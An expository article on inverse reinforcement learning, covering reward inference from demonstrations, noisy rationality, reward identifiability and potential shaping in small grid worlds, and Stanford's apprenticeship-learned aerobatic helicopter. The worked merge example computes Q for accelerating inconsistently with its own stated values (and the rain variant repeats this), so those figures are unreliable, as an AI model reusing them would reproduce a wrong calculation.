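# Inferring rewards from human demonstrations, and what this implies for machine autonomy

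## How a machine can learn a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal that would explain a person's behaviour. It is part of imitation learning, which covers any method that learns to act from demonstrations, whether or not it infers a goal. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, made up of a sequence of situations and the action the person took in each. Engineers have used demonstrations to fly helicopters, plan routes, steer cars and train language models, largely because many tasks are easier to perform than to specify.

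It is hard to write a score by hand for merging onto a crowded motorway. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try one that adds a point when the merging car, near the junction, brings its speed closer to that of the car already in the lane, and subtracts a point when the speeds drift apart. This leaves out the gaps to the cars ahead and behind, and each addition needs a weight against the others. City driving adds more aims, and somebody has to decide, in an example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as their example because its aims are hard to trade off. Yet ordinary drivers make these trade-offs daily, and researchers already have recordings of them doing it.

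### A model of the task

Most IRL methods describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

(S, A, T, R, γ)

S is the set of states, or possible situations. For the merge, a state lists the positions and speeds of the nearby cars. A is the set of actions, such as braking or accelerating. T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and these chances make up the "dynamics" of the task. The reward function R gives a number to each state or action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything relevant about the past.

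A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward a driver can expect from there on. The corresponding number for an action is Q, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever comes next:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. For example, a driver on the ramp can accelerate and merge ahead of the nearest car, or brake and merge behind it. In this invented example, a safe place in the lane has a value of 10, a near-collision has a value of −10, and γ is 0.9. Braking has an immediate reward of −2.5 for lost time and then leads safely into the lane, so its Q is −2.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 6.5. Accelerating has an immediate reward of 0 but ends in a near-collision one time in ten, so its Q is 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10)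 = 7.2. The best policy in this state is therefore to accelerate.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, R, from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given R and looks for a good policy, usually by trial and error.

### Copying the action or inferring the reward

The more direct use of a recording is behaviour cloning. The learner fits a model that predicts the driver's action from the state, using every recorded moment as a training example. It needs no reward and no knowledge of T. It doesn't need a skilled driver either, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; it will reproduce poor driving as readily as good.

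In IRL, someone usually has to fix the form of the reward first, often as a weighted sum of features such as the gap to the next car, the difference in speed and the time lost. The algorithm then searches for the weights. It tries a set, solves the MDP to find how a driver with that reward would behave, compares this behaviour with the recordings, adjusts the weights and repeats. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most IRL algorithms as alternating between two coupled steps of this kind. The loop takes a lot of computation because each new set of weights means solving the whole task again, and it relies on an assumption about how the person chooses. The engineer then still needs a planner or a round of reinforcement learning to turn the learned reward into driving.

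An inferred reward may still describe the task when circumstances change. Suppose it rains, and accelerating now ends in a near-collision three times in ten, while braking works as before. The Q of accelerating falls to 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 3.6, while the Q of braking stays at 6.5. A planner that has the reward and the new probabilities will brake. A clone trained only on dry roads has no example that links rain with braking, and may well go on accelerating. Arora and Doshi trace to the computer scientist Stuart Russell the argument that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a copied policy useless, while the reward stays the same and at most needs extending to new states. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient).

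Rawat and Rust describe a test by Fu and colleagues (2018) of whether a learned reward remains useful when the learner's body changes. The experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant trained with an imitation method whose internal reward had absorbed the mechanics of the original body failed completely. A second method, built to separate the reward from those mechanics, produced a reward with which the damaged ant could learn a new crawling gait. The mathematical guarantee for the second method applies only when every action has a single certain outcome and the reward depends on the state alone.

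More generally, demonstrations recorded under one set of dynamics only partly determine the reward, because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and the undetermined part can matter elsewhere. Rawat and Rust imagine a car that learns its reward in a city without separating drivers' preferences from the effects of city traffic, and then drives badly in the countryside. Earlier proofs showed that observing the expert under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs with an algorithm that chooses the conditions for each new demonstration, much as a robotics laboratory might change an object's friction or weight before asking the operator to handle it again. The algorithm learned equally transferable rewards from up to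 five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. The case for learning rewards instead of copying policies is therefore strongest when somebody can vary the conditions and ask for more demonstrations, which a fixed archive of motorway traffic does not allow.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

Real drivers facing the dry-road merge a hundred times will not accelerate a hundred times. If a learner assumed perfect choice, one instance of braking would rule out every reward under which accelerating is better. The usual remedy is to assume noisy rationality: people choose better actions exponentially more often, but not always. In symbols,

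P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/β)

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the person. The probability of an action is thus proportional to exp(Q/β), and the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Q is the long-run worth of the action, as before. β is the amount of noise, in the same units as Q. (Many papers use its inverse, so that a high number there means a careful demonstrator.)

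In the dry-road merge, Q is 7.2 for accelerating and 6.5 for braking, a gap of 0.7. With β = 1, the driver is exp(0.7) ≈ 2 times as likely to accelerate as to brake, and so accelerates about two-thirds of the time. With β = 0.2, that share rises to 97 per cent. With β = 5, it falls to 53 per cent, close to an even chance.

IRL runs this calculation in reverse. If a driver accelerates twice as often as he brakes, the Q of accelerating is higher than the Q of braking by about 0.7 times β. His driving doesn't reveal the level of either Q, because adding 100 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. It doesn't reveal the scale either, because a gap of 7 with β = 10 would produce the same driving as a gap of 0.7 with β = 1. The learner has to get β from another source or fix it by convention.

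A good fit also doesn't prove that the machine has found the goal. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. With β = 1, planning with this reward reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly. The machine would still accelerate two times in three in the rain, because the reward only restates the old policy.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives this formula in two ways. Economists suppose that each action carries a small extra gain or loss that the driver feels but the observer cannot see, and that the driver takes the action with the highest total. If these hidden shocks have a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Machine-learning researchers suppose instead that the agent chooses probabilities and earns a bonus for entropy, that is, for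 spreading out its choices. Kang proves that when the shocks and the bonus are scaled to match, both models give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded runs, so no number of recordings could show which is right.

The less common choice is not a mistake on either account. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who were the first to bring the formula into IRL according to Rawat and Rust, did treat it as one. They computed Q as though every later choice would be perfect, which makes any departure from the best action an error. The value of standing at the dry-road merge is 7.2 if only the best action counts, but about 7.6 (the logarithm of exp(7.2) + exp(6.5)) if the driver also benefits from hidden reasons for choosing one way or the other. All these versions assume that departures from the best action are random around a true Q, which is false for a person with a consistent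 bias.

### Origins in control, economics and machine learning

Control engineers studied the inverse problem well before machine learning researchers did. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Kalaba and Bellman (1963) started from an optimal policy and looked for the criteria that lead to it. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) looked for all the performance measures under which a given control law is optimal. For linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs, he showed that a stable law is optimal for some such cost exactly when a quantity called the return difference is at least one in magnitude at every frequency. In practice, this means feedback must reduce the effect of variations in the components.

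Researchers applied this approach to people almost at once. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) observed that engineers who could not define good performance tended to try one measure after another until the result looked right. They proposed to assume that a human operator is already optimising something, and to calculate what. They tried their technique on published models of human operators and got inconclusive results, though some trends fitted the assumption. They also saw the need to restrict the candidate measures in advance, because even an unstable system counts as optimal if any measure is allowed.

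Economists reached the same problem by studying consumers and workers. In 1987 Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of single choices to sequences of choices, an approach that economists call structural estimation. The aim was to predict behaviour under conditions nobody had yet observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, at a rate that has varied too little to show what a cut would do. Using the same reasoning as in the example of rain and merging, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated how the same owners would act under other rates.

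*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998), a three-page abstract for a conference on learning theory, brought the problem into reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi report that one purpose was to model human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify. The main weakness is that the reward is not identifiable, meaning that even perfect information about optimal behaviour cannot single out one reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with this observation.

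### Autonomy and three possible limits

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving, correcting or being able to stop it. A car that has learned to merge can propose the manoeuvre and wait for the driver to agree, carry it out while the driver watches, ready to brake, or carry it out with nobody able to intervene. Autonomy is separate from ability, since a person can closely supervise an excellent driving system or leave a poor one alone.

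Dependence on demonstrations might restrict a machine's autonomy in three ways. First, it might limit the machine's skill, since a system that learns to merge from human drivers might never merge better than they do, or might fail in situations they never demonstrated. Second, it would keep people involved as a source of data, because each new road, vehicle or task would require new recordings or corrections. Third, it might limit the machine's authority to act alone. Even if the system drove very well and had plenty of recordings, the reward it inferred could still be too uncertain to act on without someone able to check and overrule it.

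## A small grid world where many rewards fit the same behaviour

The uncertainty in an inferred reward is easiest to see in a task small enough to write out. In their 2000 paper, Ng and Russell used a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in the lower-left corner and tries to reach the upper-right corner, where the task ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only the goal square carries a reward. The learner receives the best action for every square and the probability of every move, and has to work out the reward.

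The agent in this grid world always chooses well, and the learner has its whole policy instead of a few recordings. No engineer with a real demonstrator has this much to work with. Even so, a great many rewards would produce exactly the same policy.

### The condition a reward must meet

Ng and Russell began by working out which rewards make the observed policy a best one. They assumed that the reward depends only on the square, so that R is a list of 25 numbers, and they relabelled the actions so that the expert's choice in every square has the name a₁. The policy is then optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

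(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Pₐ₁ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the chance that the expert's action takes the agent from square i to square j. Pₐ is the corresponding table for the alternative action, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left, which is how *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives it. If the agent always follows the expert, the value of a square is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next square, so V = R + γPₐ₁V. Solving for V gives (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R. The inverse matrix equals I + γPₐ₁ + γ²Pₐ₁² and so on, with one term for each further step, so multiplying R by it adds up the discounted rewards over the whole future. Multiplying V by Pₐ₁ then gives the average value of the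 squares the expert's action leads to, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the same average for the alternative. The immediate reward drops out because the agent collects it whichever way it moves. The formula therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to squares at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to. With three alternatives in each of 25 squares, that makes 75 inequalities on 25 unknown rewards.

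A world of two squares shows how loosely these inequalities can constrain the reward. Suppose the expert moves from the left square to the right one and then stays there, while the alternative action always leads to the left square. With γ = 0.9, the right square is worth 10 times its own reward, and the left square is worth its own reward plus 9 times the right one's. The inequalities therefore hold whenever the reward on the right is at least as large as the reward on the left. For example, the left and right rewards could be 0 and 1, −3 and −2, or −100 and 100.

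A reward of zero in both squares also passes, because the left side of the formula is then zero whatever the matrices contain, and the condition allows zero. The same goes for any reward that is equal in all squares. The agent's actions then make no difference to its reward, so every policy is optimal, and the reward fits any behaviour without explaining it. Cao and colleagues point out another uninformative solution for rewards that can also depend on the action, which gives any positive reward for whatever the expert did and zero for anything else.

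### Picking one reward by margin and simplicity

Ng and Russell therefore needed a reason to prefer one fitting reward to another, and they chose two. A good reward should separate the expert's action clearly from the next best one, and it should be simple, with few squares carrying any reward. Their algorithm maximises

Σ (value of the expert's next square − value of the best alternative's next square) − λ Σ |R|

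where both sums run over all squares and the values are averages over the possible moves. The search covers only rewards that meet the condition above and stay between −Rmax and Rmax. Without that bound, the algorithm could widen the margin for ever by multiplying all the rewards by a larger number. The penalty λ sets the price of complexity. Every part of the problem is linear or can be rewritten as linear, so a standard linear program solves it efficiently.

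In the two-square world, the margin in each square is the reward on the right minus the reward on the left, and the total margin is twice that. With a bound of 1 and no penalty, the program returns 1 on the right and −1 on the left. If the expert's real rewards were 1 and 0, this answer produces the correct behaviour but wrongly gives the left square a negative reward. An engineer who knows that the rewards are never negative can add that as a constraint, and the program then returns 1 and 0. With the penalty included, raising the right reward or lowering the left reward by one unit from zero adds 2 to the total margin and λ to the penalty, so for any λ above 2 the best answer is zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues prove that every such task has a threshold like this, and they suggest setting λ just below it to get the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere.

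Plots reproduced by The Gradient show that the rewards Ng and Russell recovered on the five-by-five grid became simpler as they raised the penalty. The programmer Shaz-5 re-implemented the test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and obtained a reward close to the true one. Zhu and colleagues ran the same program on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions and a 10 per cent chance of a random move, which took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where a random reward would score about 0, and planning with it gave the expert's action in 94 per cent of squares. In the other 6 per cent, the planner probably chose an equally good action, since the condition guarantees only that the expert's action is among the best under the recovered reward.

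Two further experiments used continuous states, so a reward could not be listed for each one. In the "mountain car" task, the state is a car's position and speed, and the true reward is −1 for each step until the car reaches the top of a hill. Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, and by Shaz-5's account the result captured the structure of the true reward. The last experiment used a continuous version of the grid and gave the learner only sampled runs. The algorithm compared the expert's runs with those of a growing collection of other policies, chose the reward weights that made the expert outscore them by the most, found the best policy for those weights and added it to the collection. This produced reasonable solutions. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) judges the method not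 very practical or efficient but values it as a first step.

In all of these tests, the experimenters wrote the true reward themselves, so they could compare it with the inferred one. They also made sure that a single fixed reward explained the behaviour. When none does, the program tends to return a reward of zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a snake on a 48-by-48 grid that chases a target, which jumps to a random square whenever the snake reaches it. No single fixed reward explains all of the snake's moves. The researchers therefore split the recording at each jump and inferred a separate reward for each piece, but in this test they supplied the splitting points themselves.

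### Rewards that agree until the task changes

The margin and simplicity criteria rule out empty rewards, but a reward with plenty of content can still fit the behaviour perfectly and be wrong. For example, an invented task has three states, A, B and C. Action x moves the agent from A to B and from B to C, where the task ends. Action y leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.9, and the table gives three candidate rewards.

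| Action | Prize | Loan | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| x in A (moves to B) | 0 | 4.5 | −0.1 |
| y in A (stays) | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| x in B (moves to C and ends) | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| y in B (stays) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The prize reward gives 1 for finishing. In B, taking x is worth 1 and waiting a step first, by taking y, is worth 0.9. In A, the same two choices are worth 0.9 and 0.81, so the best policy is to take x twice. The loan reward looks quite different but has the same best policy. The agent gains 4.5 on moving to B and loses 5 on leaving it, so with the prize of 1, the final step gives −4. Because the loss of 5 comes one step after the gain, it is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the gain. Waiting in B gives −0.5, which cancels the 0.5 the agent gains by delaying the loss for a step. The toll reward gives −0.1 for every action except the one that finishes. Under all three rewards,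 x beats y by 0.09 in A and by 0.1 in B.

This is an instance of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, analysed a year before the grid-world paper. Engineers use it to give a reinforcement learner hints along the way without changing the task. They pick any number Φ(s), the "potential", for each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any route the additions cancel from one step to the next, until only the potential of the starting state is left, and no action can change that. The loan reward is the prize reward with a potential of 5 in B and 0 in A and C. The toll reward has a potential of 1 in A and B and 0 in C.

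Ng, Harada and Russell proved that neither shaping nor multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes the best policy. They also proved that any other change to the reward may alter the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the first result back to Porteus (1975) and add that the second relies on a technical assumption about which moves are possible. More rewards are equivalent for a single known task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the best policies in each particular task.

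Suppose somebody rewires the controls in A so that x keeps the agent there and y moves it to B. An agent with the prize reward takes y, then x, and finishes. An agent with the loan reward still collects 4.5 for taking x in A, but now it stays there and avoids the loss of 4 in B. Repeating x for ever is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, while moving on is worth 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, so this agent never reaches C.

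The theorem still holds, because it adds the 4.5 to the move from A to B, whichever action causes it. Under that rule, y would now earn the 4.5 and the agent would continue to C. The table instead adds the 4.5 to the action x. Recordings made with the old controls can't show which is right, because x in A and the move to B always occurred together.

Ambiguity between candidate rewards is harmful if they lead to different behaviour in a situation the machine will meet, and harmless otherwise. Prize and loan lead to the same behaviour under the old controls but not under the new ones, so an engineer can't tell whether the ambiguity is harmful by looking at the rewards alone. Even doubling every reward, which makes no difference to a planner that only maximises the total, can change its behaviour once somebody adds a separate penalty for fuel.

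### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

A perfectly rational demonstrator reveals only which action is better. If the prize for finishing were 7 instead of 1, the recordings would look the same. A noisily rational one, like the driver at the merge, also shows how much better the action is, provided the observer knows the noise level β. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much this helps. They supposed that the observer knows the person's policy π in full, along with β, the discount factor and the dynamics T. The observer can then pick any number v(s) for each state, and there is exactly one reward that gives the states those values and produces that policy:

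R(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

If v is zero everywhere, this is the log-probability reward, which only restates the policy. Any other v adds a shaping term whose potential is −v. Noisy choices therefore determine the reward only up to shaping.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. States A and B have four rewards to find and two frequencies to observe, and the two undetermined numbers are the potentials of A and B. Cao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that behaviour depends only on Q, which combines present and future reward.

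Economists had reached a similar result by 2002. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that records of choices identify people's payoffs only if the analyst first fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden shocks and the payoffs of one reference action. In the three-state task, an analyst might adopt the convention that waiting is worth nothing in either state, which leaves the prize reward as the only candidate. If the person's true reward is a toll on every step, the analyst will then report a prize that does not exist.

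The problem also appears in current software. The documentation of econirl, a package for estimating rewards, includes *Gridworld navigation*, a test on an eight-by-eight grid. Two estimators from economics came within 0.0004 and 0.0081 of the true choice probabilities, but the documentation leaves out their estimates of the reward weights because the data cannot separate the weights. One of these weights is for a penalty on each step, which applies whatever the agent does.

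### Changing the conditions of the demonstration

Learning more about the reward requires a different kind of observation. Cao and colleagues consider one person, or two people with the same reward, acting in two tasks with different dynamics or discount factors. The behaviour in each task fits a set of rewards that differ by shaping terms, and only rewards in both sets remain possible. If the tasks are different enough, the remaining candidates differ only by a constant added to every reward value.

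Adding that constant does not change the best behaviour in the theorem's tasks, which never end. In a task that can end, this holds only if the agent keeps receiving the constant afterwards. If we added 1 to every prize reward in A and B but nothing in C, waiting in B for ever would be worth 10 and finishing only 2.

Observing a person in two different tasks may not be enough to identify their reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this happens when one potential in the first task and another in the second can turn the original reward into the same new reward. The rewired controls are an example. Somebody who watches a person under the old and the new wiring can rule out the loan, but not the toll, because A and B have the same potential under the toll, so it makes no difference which action leads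 from one to the other. Yet the prize describes a person who wants the job finished, while the toll describes one who wants to be rid of it. If they could quit from A for a reward of zero, the first would carry on to C, which is worth 0.9, and the second would quit at once to avoid losing 0.1.

Changing the person's patience separates all three rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5 and the loan reward, a person would move to B and stay there, losing 0.5 a step, which is worth −1 in total, rather than lose 4 by leaving. With the prize or the toll, the person would finish, but x would be ahead of y in B by 0.5 under the prize and by only 0.1 under the toll, which shows in how often a noisy person hesitates. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this case of equal dynamics and unequal discount factors separately, and extends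 the analysis to three environments. The method depends on knowing how patient each person is, which is hard to measure from outside. The differences also have to be large, because, as Cao and colleagues note, when the two tasks give nearly the same equations, small errors in the estimated policy can become large errors in the reward.

A deadline can also distinguish these rewards within a single task. On the last step, the choice depends only on immediate rewards because there are no later ones. In B, x is then ahead by 1 under the prize and by 0.1 under the toll, while y is ahead by 3.5 under the loan. Building on work by Kim and colleagues (2021), Cao and colleagues proved that one task with a known deadline can identify the reward up to a constant, if the reward stays the same over time and the person's possible routes are varied enough. When each action has only one possible outcome,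 it is sufficient that the person can wait in the starting state, that every other state is at most d steps away, and that the deadline is at least d + 1 steps away. For A, B and C, three steps would be enough. A deadline would not identify the reward for a courier who must always alternate between the depot and a customer. A bonus for each visit to the depot would change none of the courier's choices, because no choice changes the number of visits.

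Cao and colleagues cite Amin and Singh (2016) and Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) for the case of perfectly rational demonstrators. If the observer can choose suitable environments, a reward that depends only on the state can be identified up to a constant and a scale. The scale cannot be determined because a perfectly rational demonstrator never shows how much better one action is than another.

### More demonstrations, and acting on what remains

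All these theorems assume that the observer already knows the policy. In practice, the observer estimates it from a limited number of runs. Until recently, the proven bound on IRL's error shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues (2024) had proved a faster 1/n rate for behaviour cloning, even though it doesn't use the dynamics of the task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL can match that rate. Going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 divides the old bound by ten and the new one by a hundred.

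Their method chooses the reward that minimises the gap between the demonstrator's score and the best possible score, where both scores include the entropy bonus. They show that, with unlimited data, this is the same as choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. The fast rate applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features, and it doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state. If no such reward fits the person exactly, the learner still approaches the best available fit at that rate. When actions have deterministic outcomes and some reward in the family fits exactly, no method can improve on the rate for estimating the weights by more than a logarithmic factor.

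The rate applies to both the mismatch between the learner's runs and the person's and the squared error in the reward weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour scale each direction of the second error by how sharply the fit gets worse when the weights move that way, so a change in the weights that leaves the predicted behaviour the same counts as zero error. Moving from the prize reward to the loan is such a change. Ten thousand recordings with the old controls would establish very accurately how often the person takes x, but they would not help the learner choose between the prize and the loan.

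This does no harm while the task stays the same. Foster and colleagues also showed that a learner whose runs closely resemble the expert's will score nearly as well as the expert, even if the learner doesn't know the reward. A machine that takes x twice collects the same total as the person under each of the three rewards in the table.

With the rewired controls, no policy does well under every candidate. Suppose a planner considers the prize and the loan equally likely. Repeating x in A is worth 0 under the prize and 45 under the loan, an average of 22.5. Going on to C is worth 0.9 and −3.6, an average of −1.35, so the planner stays in A. A more cautious planner, which picks the action with the smallest worst-case regret, also stays there, because staying loses at most 0.9 and going on could lose 48.6. If the person wanted the prize, both planners fail at the task. The candidate with the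 largest numbers determines both choices, and because a potential can be of any size, there is no worst case until somebody limits the candidates.

A single further demonstration would help more than either kind of planning. With the new controls, a reliable person takes y in A if they want the prize, and x if they have the loan reward. The algorithm by Villin and colleagues, which chooses the conditions for each new demonstration, automates the search for tests like this one. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that does not choose its tasks. It acts for a person in one task after another, and whenever it surprises the person by choosing worse than they would have, they demonstrate what it should have done. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small. This lets the machine work alone most of the time, but the person still has to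 watch every task closely enough to notice mistakes, and each mistake has to be tolerable, as idling in square A is but misjudging a merge in a car may not be.

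## Stanford's aerobatic helicopter, taught by an imperfect pilot

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng introduced a method that aimed to perform as well as the demonstrator, without trying to find the one true reward. It led to a series of experiments at Stanford University in which a radio-controlled helicopter learned aerobatics from human pilots. The main pilot said the helicopter eventually flew better than he did.

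### Matching the expert's features

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. w is the list of unknown weights, whose sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs, add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

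μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of the policy is the same weighted sum of these totals, w · μ(π). Suppose the learner's totals come within a distance ε of the expert's totals, μ_E. Then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

≤ 1 × ε

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second follows because the limit on the weights keeps the length of w at most 1. The argument holds for every permitted w, so the learner scores within ε of the expert even if nobody finds the weights.

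Abbeel and Ng searched for a policy with the right totals using a loop much like the one in Ng and Russell's experiment with sampled runs. The loop starts with a random policy. Each round finds the weights that most favour the expert over the policies collected so far, then adds the best policy for those weights to the collection. Abbeel and Ng added a stopping rule, which ends the loop when no permitted weights let the expert outscore every policy in the collection by more than ε.

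Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in the final collection scores within ε of the expert. Nobody knows which one, so a person can inspect the policies and choose, or the machine can draw one at random at the start of each run, with the odds set so that the average feature totals come close to the expert's. Such a mixture can behave quite differently from the expert. If a driver splits every trip equally between two lanes, a car that picks one lane at random for the whole trip has the same feature expectations. The two score equally only if the driver doesn't care about anything the features leave out, such as variety. If the true reward depends on something else, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the missing part.

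Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough. The number depends on how many features there are, and not on how many states:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 15 features, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible score, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. This bound is cautious, and in the driving experiment a single two-minute demonstration was enough to reproduce a style.

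The experiment used a simulated motorway on which the learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car could only steer into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five features recorded its position across the road and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove in five styles, some deliberately dangerous. For each style the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection.

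| Driving style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

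The learner imitated every style recognisably. The researchers had demonstrated the styles by driving, without writing down a reward, so there was no true reward to score the learner against. Most of the learned weights make sense, but the driver in the last row was indifferent to other cars, and the learned weights slightly reward hitting them. As in the grid world, many other rewards would lead to much the same driving.

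### Flips, rolls and funnels in 2006

A bad guess at the weights is harmless in a simulator but can crash a real helicopter, which is unstable and needs constant correction. In a 2008 university press release, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly*, Abbeel compared flying one to balancing a long pole on the palm of the hand.

Stanford's project page dates the first autonomous flips, rolls and "funnels" to November 2006. In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle, steeply tilted, with its tail or nose pointing at the centre. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2007) describes two uses of a pilot's flights. The first was to learn the helicopter's dynamics. Standard exploration methods try out unfamiliar actions and would have wrecked the helicopter, so the pilot moved each control back and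 forth at varying speeds while flying upright. Five minutes of this gave a model good enough for flips and rolls.

The second purpose was to set the cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed. It had 24 features, including the squared errors in position, speed and orientation, and the squared change in each control from one moment to the next. The researchers ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weights, but the intermediate weights it produced were often unsafe to fly. They kept its principle but adjusted the weights by hand, comparing the controller's flying with the pilot's and raising or lowering the weights on the features that differed most.

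For the flip, one of the researchers spent about an hour choosing reward weights until the controller could flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it hadn't done in the pilot's flips, so the researchers increased the penalty on changes in the controls. This produced the final controller, and they used the same weights for the roll.

They also wrote the target paths by hand. This worked very well for the funnel, whose path is a circle. The helicopter flew twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres, an accuracy that Abbeel and colleagues say expert pilots can keep up for one or two circuits at most. It performed flips and rolls reliably, but only at the level of a novice. It repeatedly failed at the "tic-toc", in which it points its tail at the ground and swings from side to side like an upside-down pendulum. The relationship between its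 pitch, thrust and movement is so complicated that the researchers could not write down a path the helicopter could physically follow.

### Inferring the flight the pilot intended

An expert's flight is at least physically possible. Replaying the pilot's stick movements would not work, because a gust of wind would soon push the helicopter off course and the movements would no longer fit its position. The researchers could instead use the path of a recorded flight as the target and let a controller correct for the wind. But the helicopter would then repeat the pilot's errors, as *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control*, a later overview by the same group, points out. For example, a pilot trying to flip the helicopter in place usually lets it drift.

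In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) observed that repeated attempts tend to be "suboptimal in different ways", so several flawed flights could reveal the one the pilot intended. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the complete system.

The researchers first use 20 minutes of flight data to build a crude model of the helicopter's dynamics, which they can reuse for every new manoeuvre. The model predicts the helicopter's acceleration and rotation from its current motion and the four controls. It leaves out the air that the helicopter stirs up, and in violent manoeuvres its predictions of vertical acceleration can be wrong by as much as 3g.

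The pilot, Garett Oku, then flies the new manoeuvre about ten times. The researchers keep the good attempts, typically about five.

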